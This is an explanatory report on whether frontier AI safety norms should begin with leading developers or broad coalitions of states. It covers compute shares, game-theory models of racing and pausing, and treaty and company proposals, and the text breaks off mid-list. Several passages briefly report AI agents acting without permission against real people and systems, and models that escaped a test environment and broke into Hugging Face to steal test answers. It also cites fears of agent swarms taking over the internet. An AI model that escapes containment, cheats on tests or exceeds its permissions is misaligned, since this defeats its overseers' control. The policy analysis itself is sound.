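# Should frontier AI safety norms start among leading developers or broad coalitions

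## What the choice is and who is able to break a frontier AI safety norm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long jobs on a computer by themselves. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States or China, but the risks reach people everywhere. The risks listed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) include practical help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

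Many governments, companies and campaign groups want common rules for building frontier AI safely, but they disagree about who should agree on the rules first. Some would start with the leading developers, meaning the companies at the frontier and, in some versions, the states that host them. Others would start with a broad coalition open to most or all states, including non-developer states (those with no company at the frontier), and often working with campaigners. Others propose starting with a small group designed to grow. The order matters because most states cannot break a rule about frontier AI, and the few actors that could would also bear most of the burden of following it.

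### What a safety norm is

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how developers should build, test, report on or release frontier AI, whether or not it is written into law. A law has a narrower reach but is enforceable, because one state makes it and that state's courts and agencies can punish violators within their jurisdiction. A treaty is an agreement among states and binds only those that join. A technical standard specifies how to do something, such as which tests to run and how to record the results, but not whether anyone has to do it.

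One expectation can take all of these forms. For example, outside testing of new models might begin as something a few companies do and others come to expect. A standards body can then specify the tests, a parliament can make them compulsory, and states can agree by treaty to require them. Many norms never become more than expectations. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new international bodies, classes such informal rules as soft law. They are less precise and less enforceable than legislation, but they can still carry force, and they remain available when talks on stronger rules stall.

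AI governance is still mostly non-binding. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the provisions of AI rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union. Sixteen had rules in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required companies to evaluate the models they build. The sample excludes the United States, where California's Senate Bill 53 places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

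Frontier AI safety norms can differ widely, as three possible examples show. Under a reporting norm, developers tell the authorities about serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues point to tests that two frontier developers and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described in July 2026, in which AI agents had acted without permission against real people and computer systems. UK AISI alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Under a testing norm, developers let outsiders examine a model before they release it. Under a pace norm, developers do not let AI build its own successors faster than safeguards allow. The worry is that AI systems doing AI research could raise capabilities faster than people can learn to check and control the results.

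### Who builds frontier AI, and where the computing is

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models but are behind them. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and new ones can appear with little warning. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

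Chinese developers are several months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

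Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. According to estimates published in October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for the rest of the world. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses an older, commonly quoted split of 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 5 for the EU. The older figures come from a count of large computing clusters and the newer ones from customs and production records, so the difference between 15 and 10 per cent is not evidence that China's share has fallen.

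China's true share of AI computing is uncertain for other reasons too. Epoch AI's estimate of just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025 counts only what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips are equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 processors, with a middle value of 660,000 that would make up about a third of all China's AI computing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electric power. Epoch AI also notes that smuggling estimates omit the computing that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, which US rules generally permit.

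Within the United States, the companies that own AI computing are also often not the ones that use it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing, by Epoch AI's count. The best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta) probably had access to less than half of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing, so a cloud company that never trains a frontier model can be in a position to cut off a developer that does.

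Countries away from the frontier have assets of their own. A middle power is a state other than the United States or China that has real influence or something others need, such as a large market or a chip-making firm. The clearest example is Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Abecassis and colleagues add talent to the list, since 87 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Which countries are at the frontier also depends on how it is defined. Schwab and colleagues count France and Canada as non-developers because Mistral AI and Cohere, which train general-purpose models there, fall below the 10<sup>26</sup> line on estimated computing.

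### Who could break each norm

A developer breaks the reporting norm by not reporting an incident. Any company that trains or runs a powerful model can do this, and outsiders may never find out. A government can also break the norm by telling a company to keep an incident secret. Non-developer states play a smaller part. Incidents will also happen where people use the models, and a state without a working reporting channel will not pass them on. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in their sample mostly use channels borrowed from other regulation, and fall on those who use or supply AI applications, seldom on model developers.

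Many more actors can break the testing norm, because it applies to anyone who releases a model strong enough to be worth testing, and that group grows as capabilities spread. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a current example of outside testing of a Chinese model. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. They were testing it before the weights were due but after the model's release, so this falls short of the norm, which calls for testing before release. Testing first matters most for open weights, since a developer cannot recall a file that others have already downloaded.

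Fewer developers could break the pace norm than any of the others. Breaking it takes a model good enough to do AI research and enough computing to run many copies at once. The likely candidates today are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and perhaps xAI and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. But a norm that slows the leaders gives others time to catch up. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues for estimating how the gap would change if American companies slowed down together. It separates what China produces at home (computing, talent and data) from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, help from American models, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).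 If the American contribution is large, an American slowdown slows China too. Otherwise, Chinese companies could become able to break the pace norm while the American companies are still keeping it.

A state is critical to a norm if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's acceptance. The United States is critical to all three example norms, but whether China is critical depends on the norm. China is clearly critical to a worldwide testing norm, and it is critical to the pace norm if its companies can close the gap on their own.

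### Two choices that look like one

People who debate where to start often argue at once about whether companies or governments should make the commitment and whether the group should be small or large. A company pact could include three American developers or every model developer in the world, including the dozens in China, and a government agreement could include two countries or 190. If someone objects to a company pledge because poorer countries had no voice in it, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not answer the objection, because those countries would have no voice in that either.

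A club is a group that limits its membership by capability, alliance or accepted standards. According to *International AI Institutions*, clubs such as the G7 can often set policy faster because their members already think somewhat alike. The table lists four possible starting groups and who each would leave out.

| Starting group | Members | Possible violators inside | Possible violators outside |
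|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, perhaps with others | Those that sign | Every developer that declines, and governments |
| The United States and China | Two governments | Nearly all of today's strongest developers, through the states that host them | Future developers elsewhere |
| Allied democracies | The G7, for example | American developers, if Washington joins | Chinese developers |
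| All willing states | Any state that wants to join | Depends on whether the United States and China are willing | Developers in whichever of the two stays out |

Companies can act quickly because a chief executive can adopt or drop a policy without a vote in parliament. Governments move more slowly but can compel unwilling firms to take part.

### Why a good rule can still fail

The central difficulty is free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without sharing the cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three companies, and that each one that waits three months before its next step loses 10 but spares the world 100 in expected damage, including 5 to each of the three companies. A company that waits alone loses 10 to save itself 5, so it will not wait if it counts only its own losses. If all three wait, each loses 10 and saves 15, for a net gain of 5.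 But if one goes ahead while the other two wait, it saves 10 and loses nothing. The other two now lose 10 each to save 10, so they have no reason to keep waiting and the pact fails. Real competition makes this worse, because the company that goes ahead may take its rivals' customers. Everyone outside the three companies saves 85 of every 100 at no cost, which explains why states with no AI industry may be keener on the rule than those who would have to keep it.

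A holdout is an actor that could breach a norm and has not accepted it, such as a company that goes ahead without having signed. A state that cannot build frontier AI is not a holdout, even if it refuses to sign a pace norm.

An agreement can bring in holdouts by asking less of everyone. Depth is how far an agreement changes what its members would have done anyway, and breadth is how many have joined. If every company already publishes a safety policy, an agreement in which they all promise to publish one has full breadth and no depth. Legal force is separate from depth, since a law may require no more than firms already do.

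Members who give something up will want to verify that others are keeping to the agreement. This is fairly easy for the testing norm, because the testers know whether and when they received the model. Under the reporting norm, a lack of reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that someone hid it. The pace norm is the hardest to check, because the work happens inside a company before there is a product to inspect. Large-scale computing leaves physical traces, but they are patchy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The top of its range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. An inspector relying only on trade statistics could miss a lot.

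### What would make a norm durable

Four questions test whether a norm is likely to last:

1. Do those able to breach it accept it?
2. Do they comply when compliance costs them something?
3. Does it spread to others?
4. Does it survive a war or a change of government?

A developer gives up little just by accepting a norm. It can sign the reporting norm in a quiet year, and nobody learns much about whether it will comply until it has an incident that would embarrass it in front of customers or regulators. A developer can also comply with a norm it hasn't accepted. Stigma, meaning disapproval strong enough to change the behaviour even of those who never accepted a norm, might lead a holdout to let testers in. But that holdout has promised nothing, and it can stop when complying would mean giving up more.

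Spread matters because the list of capable actors changes. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, a pact among the three leading companies of December 2026 will, by the following summer, not cover many of the firms able to do what its members can do today. Growing concentration could instead shorten the list. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic held a fifth of the world's AI computing and grew it a third faster than the world total grows, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Once enough states have joined a norm, others may join simply because so many already have, a stage known as a norm cascade. But spread cannot replace acceptance by those at the frontier, because no laboratory would slow down if a hundred states without a frontier developer adopted the pace norm.

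A new agreement cannot yet have shown that it will last. The United States has 72 per cent of AI computing, so one election there can change the government that oversees most of it. A war involving Taiwan would strain both the supply of chips and any trust Washington and Beijing had built. Even a norm that all the leading companies accept, keep when it puts them at a disadvantage and pass on to newcomers can end after either event if it rests on the policy of one administration.

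## The case for starting with the companies and countries that build frontier AI

People who want to start with the leading developers point out that few others could break a norm on the pace of AI development. They also argue that a small group of capable parties can agree on more, and sooner, than a large one.

### Why fewer parties might agree on more

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which examines how free riding depends on group size. In a small group, each member gets a large share of the common benefit, so contributing may be worthwhile even if others do not, and the others notice when somebody stops. In a large group, each share is tiny and a missing contribution goes unnoticed. If the three invented companies in the earlier example merged, each three-month wait would still cost 10, but it would save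 the merged firm 15, rather than the 5 it saved each separate company. The merged firm would therefore wait even without a pact.

A norm with fewer parties is also easier to check, though the number of members able to build frontier AI matters more than the total. If every member wants to check on every other, a group of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two parties make 1 pair, five make 10, and the 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528. Large groups can avoid most of this work by giving the checking to one inspectorate, as states do in the nuclear regime, so that 193 states need only 193 inspection arrangements. For frontier AI, most of those arrangements would be trivial because a state without large computing clusters has little to inspect, so a hundred non-developer states would add little work.

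Group size probably matters more in the bargaining. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against reading much into states keeping their treaties, because many treaties require little change in behavior. They argued that more demanding treaties need a way to punish cheating. Wide membership tends to weaken a treaty's terms because each additional state whose consent is needed can insist on weaker ones. Suppose five states would accept a pause in AI development of at most 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0 months. The first two could agree on nine months on their own, but if all five must consent, no pause is possible.

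The example also shows the argument's weak point, which is that the least willing member sets the terms in a group of two just as in a group of 193. If the states that build frontier AI are the ones that would accept three months and none, starting with them produces an agreement that requires nothing.

Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. To check a developer closely, inspectors may have to see its training methods, its security weaknesses, and how many chips it has and where they are. A government might allow this for one rival that opens its own data centres in return, but not for dozens of states with nothing comparable to show. For companies, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can confirm it is keeping its commitments. This lets the evaluators see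 a company's secrets without revealing them to its competitors. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has committed to this step without waiting for the others.

Supporters also think time is short. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, whose goals are just as far from what its developers intended, could take over the entire internet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that delay also makes any agreement harder to enforce, because they expect AI chips to spread and chip production to become less concentrated, leaving inspectors with more places to look.

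### What people inside the companies propose

Employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total passed 1,200 the next day. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

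The signatories share the worry behind the pace norm and believe companies may be close to automating AI research. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing down together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

The letter comes from the leading developers but does not propose a pact among them. It also leaves open what the tools would be, and the signatories disagree about that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments from some of them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than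 a panicked reaction to a crisis. The clearest support for starting with companies comes from John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, who would rather the companies designed the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for frontier companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. To support a shared rule, OpenAI cites its decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment.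 It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and companies that use the same text can compare their scores. But further training can make a model much better at hacking or at running experiments without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same score may not be equally dangerous.

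There is no first limit yet, but Altman and Brockman want it to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they name nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a company that breaks the rule. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a proposal meant to open a negotiation, but a limit without a number does not require companies to change what they do, and the group, though small, has not yet agreed on a number.

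### A treaty that begins with two governments

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most detailed case for starting with leading states. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first two members of its governing executive council. Other states with real power or leverage over AI development could join the council later. They would keep the council small so that fewer parties have to approve a change and the agreement can adapt faster.

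The main rule concerns the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | Free |

The draft's upper threshold is a hundred times lower than the one in California's Senate Bill 53. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the draft would forbid new training runs at a scale developers have already passed.

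Enforcement depends on monitoring AI chips. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips and track new ones as factories made them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The draft also restricts some research, since better algorithms can make up for less computing power. Inspectors would check compliance with those restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers.

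Scher and colleagues do not think an agreement between the United States and China alone would be enough. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint pause without worldwide enforcement. They expect the two governments to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where offers fail. They concede that the agreement would give up the American lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the political will does not yet exist.

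### When restraint pays for two rivals

Whether two leading states would keep such a pact depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose each can hold back or race, and assign invented numbers to the outcomes. If both make the same choice, the balance between them does not change and each gets 6. If only one races, it pulls ahead and gets 10, and the other gets 2. Racing also risks a disaster that would hurt both equally. Let the expected damage to each state be *D* if one races and 1.5*D* if both do. The second racer adds less because the same disaster cannot happen twice. The table gives the result for state A, then for state B, after subtracting the damage.

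| | Damage *D* = 2 | Damage *D* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A races, B holds back | 8, 0 | 4, −4 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 8 | −4, 4 |
| Both race | 3, 3 | −3, −3 |

When the damage is 2, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 8 rather than 6 if B holds back, and 3 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 3, when they could have had 6 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the companies, and an article in China-US Focus uses it for the two governments. Verification alone cannot sustain a pact, because each side would cheat even if it knew that the other was honest. The pact also needs a penalty of more than 2 for racing.

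When the damage is 6, a state that breaks a mutual pause lowers its own payoff from 6 to 4, so mutual restraint is stable. But a mutual race is also stable, because a state that stops alone drops from −3 to −4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. In an essay for Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue that competition over AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a race.

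In a stag hunt, each side needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. At a damage of 6, holding back is the better bet for A if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will hold back too. At 4.5, the chance has to be nearly four in five. Verification is valuable in a stag hunt even without penalties, because it raises that confidence. Below 4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and above 8 each state would hold back even if the other raced.

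Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model of the same choice. A frontrunner and a laggard each either pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it builds. Four quantities set the incentives:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (coming second costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
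- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so a *C* of 3 is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it would take to succeed.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). A state that races while the other pauses improves its odds. Let *s* be the chance that racing ends safely (0.85), let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, and let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state will then keep to a mutual pause if

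*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) × *q* − 1

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1) × *q* − 1.

For two evenly matched states, with a winner's advantage of *W* = 1 and uncertainty of σ = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, the outcome is Trust, the stag hunt in the table, where a mutual pause holds if each state trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, it is Safe Harmony, where both pause regardless of what they expect from each other. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, or uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the first threshold drops to about 0.8. A pause is therefore easier to maintain when coming second is less harmful and neither state is sure that racing would succeed.

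When one state leads, the two need different values of the cost *C* to keep a mutual pause. If the frontrunner has a 73 per cent chance of winning, it will keep the pause once *C* reaches about 0.4, but the laggard will not until *C* reaches 2.8. A larger lead makes a fourth outcome possible, Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the temptation to race is strongest near parity. By their formulas, however, the *C* needed for a stable mutual pause is lowest when the two states are exactly level. This partly supports a Lawfare article's argument that a truce makes more sense the closer the race for a powerful military technology is.

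The outcome then depends on how high the two governments think *C* is. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, the summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The evidence is weaker for governments than for the public. President Trump has since rescinded that order, and in September 2026 he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy. The model also has only two players, who choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, which favours starting while the frontier is still concentrated.

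Two legal scholars, Martin and Kelly, are more confident. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That is true in the right-hand column of the table but not in the left, so their claim depends on how much damage each government expects. It also depends on inspection that works. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

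### Self-interest and antitrust law

Many critics object to who is making the proposals. Rules designed by the leading companies could protect their lead, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

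In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a disaster has to be much worse to make a laggard accept a mutual pause than to make the frontrunner accept one, because a pause tends to preserve the frontrunner's lead. A leading company's call to slow down is therefore weak evidence of either public spirit or bad faith. Amodei writes that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company gives stronger evidence of public spirit when it accepts a cost that its rivals do not share, as OpenAI did if its September pause was as expensive as it reports. The obvious safeguard against capture is for someone other than the companies to write the rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moves in that direction by setting out principles for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing.

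Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle for a pact among companies. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and it has no general exception for good motives. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on pace. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would leave paying customers with a worse product than competition would have. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the country.

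Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) call Amodei's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

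The dispute creates much more legal risk for a pace norm than for outside testing, which companies can each adopt without agreeing on how much to produce or when to release it. The plaintiffs object to an agreement to go slower, but not to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The safest legal way to set a pace norm is therefore through the government, but a pact that needs a new law or a waiver loses much of the speed that made companies attractive as a starting point.

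### Distrust between Washington and Beijing

A pact between governments avoids the antitrust problem but has to overcome deep suspicion on both sides. According to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, American AI researchers doubt that Chinese officials are sincere about safety, and Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, considers their stated concerns performative. The article in China-US Focus argues that Washington has put its own advantage ahead of shared safety.

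Supporters answer that a pact can work without trust. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher and colleagues design their agreement for parties that expect cheating, and let the United States and China each gather their own evidence. This is a good answer in the stag hunt, because each side can rely on knowing what the other is doing instead of trusting its intentions.

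But a country may still reject a deal it can verify if the terms are unattractive. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China as leverage for a mutual deal. The laggard faces the same problem in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and the published American proposals do little to solve it. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. At talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted those controls.

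## The case for starting with a broad coalition that includes countries without frontier AI

Supporters of a broad coalition do not want other governments to wait for Washington and Beijing to trust each other. UN Secretary-General António Guterres summarized their case in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that technology that will shape humanity's future "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

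### Why include states that build no frontier AI

The case for a broad coalition starts from the argument that AI harms cross borders. Developers largely settle what a model can do while they train it, but the effects appear wherever people can use it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and people may then produce it in any country where the model is available. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, makes the same point about catastrophes, because a biological weapon designed with a model's help would threaten people whatever alliance their government belonged to. Ryan argues that many developing countries are especially exposed because their health systems cannot absorb a surge of patients, their cyber defences are weak and their economies depend on a few digital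 platforms. Leicht (2026), in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, rejects most plans for middle powers to restrain frontier AI, but agrees that misuse might hit them earliest and hardest.

A state at risk has reason to want rules, but two governments could in theory write rules that protected everyone. The case for including other states in writing them therefore rests on legitimacy, meaning that those who live under a rule accept the right of others to make it. Ryan argues that states expected to comply should help shape the rules, and that poorer countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that rich ones design and present to them. This matters more for some norms than others. A reporting norm depends on officials in many countries to pass on incidents, so their unwillingness would badly weaken it. A pace norm requires almost nothing of a state without a frontier developer.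 The better argument for including such states in a pace norm is that people exposed to a danger should have a say in how much of it others create, even if a pact between two governments would work perfectly. Including every government is an imperfect way to provide that say, since many governments do not answer to their own people.

Besides chip factories and researchers, states without frontier developers have customers, energy and data centre sites that developers need. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* points to the EU's economy, Canadian energy, Brazilian and Australian natural resources and British finance, and concludes that together such countries could rival the influence of the United States and China. That assumes they act together, and their governments do not control all of these assets. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*,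 cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, and a government cannot withhold researchers who have already left. Some countries' positions may strengthen, though. Vietnam aims to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026) at the University of Cambridge.

The list of developers will change too, because the computing needed to build a model with a given dangerous capability falls over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a thousandth of the computing that a leading company uses today, and that better methods cut the computing needed for any given capability to a third each year. After seven years the requirement would have fallen 2,187-fold, and the country could build the equivalent of today's best model without buying new chips. If it had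 already joined a testing norm, it would have accepted the norm before it had a national champion to protect, though it might still change its mind once it had one.

Supporters want to start a broad coalition now because the great powers are deadlocked. Chatham House (2026) argues that the political economy of AI currently makes global coordination close to impossible, and that states should prepare to push it forward after a crisis. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Chatham House researchers expect coordination to succeed only where states can build on existing institutions. If so, a forum that most states already belong to is worth having before the crisis, even if it achieves little until then. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the American government would take up a text prepared by other countries after a crisis. Leicht thinks Washington would not let any other country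 dictate what it does about AI.

### Who has taken part so far

Most countries have had little part in AI governance. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI checked which of the 193 UN members had endorsed seven initiatives launched by groups of states, including the AI principles of the OECD and the G20. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had endorsed all seven, while 118 states had endorsed none. Belonging to the EU or the African Union did not by itself count as taking part. The result also depends heavily on which initiatives are included. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has 194 member states and adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Including that recommendation would have left hardly any state with no endorsements.

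Okolo and Raji reviewed the main AI conventions, principles and summits, focusing on the Global Majority, which they define as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. By July 2025, sixteen countries had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. None was a Global Majority country, although five Latin American countries had helped to negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues add that the other six negotiators from outside the Council's membership were high-income OECD states. No African country took part in the negotiations, and Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final.

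African governments did join an agreement they had started themselves. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Okolo and Raji want countries to help originate agreements, not just sign them afterwards, and the contrast with the European treaty fits their view. But the two agreements also differ in content, since the treaty creates legal duties while the declaration came with a proposed $60 billion fund for African AI.

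Endorsements also overstate involvement. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) draws on public documents and observation of UN and other meetings up to mid-2025, and concludes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that an earlier survey covered 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good in 38 countries and regions, and that 58 per cent of them came from Europe and North America.

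Wider participation would change what governments discuss. The African Union's AI strategy lists environmental damage and the erosion of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity among the main risks of AI. These concerns are serious, but a developer could address all of them and still release an untested model that helps people build weapons.

### A process centred on the United Nations

Ryan's essay responds to one that Dario Amodei published in June 2026. Amodei wanted governments to require outside testing of powerful models and to be able to block dangerous ones. He also proposed an international coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan accepts the domestic proposals but objects that the international one leaves out places where the risks are, and mentions developing countries only as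 recipients of benefits the coalition might hand out.

Ryan proposes four steps instead:

1. The UN General Assembly opens a process on how to verify frontier AI commitments, before the next major leap in capability.
2. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks take a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
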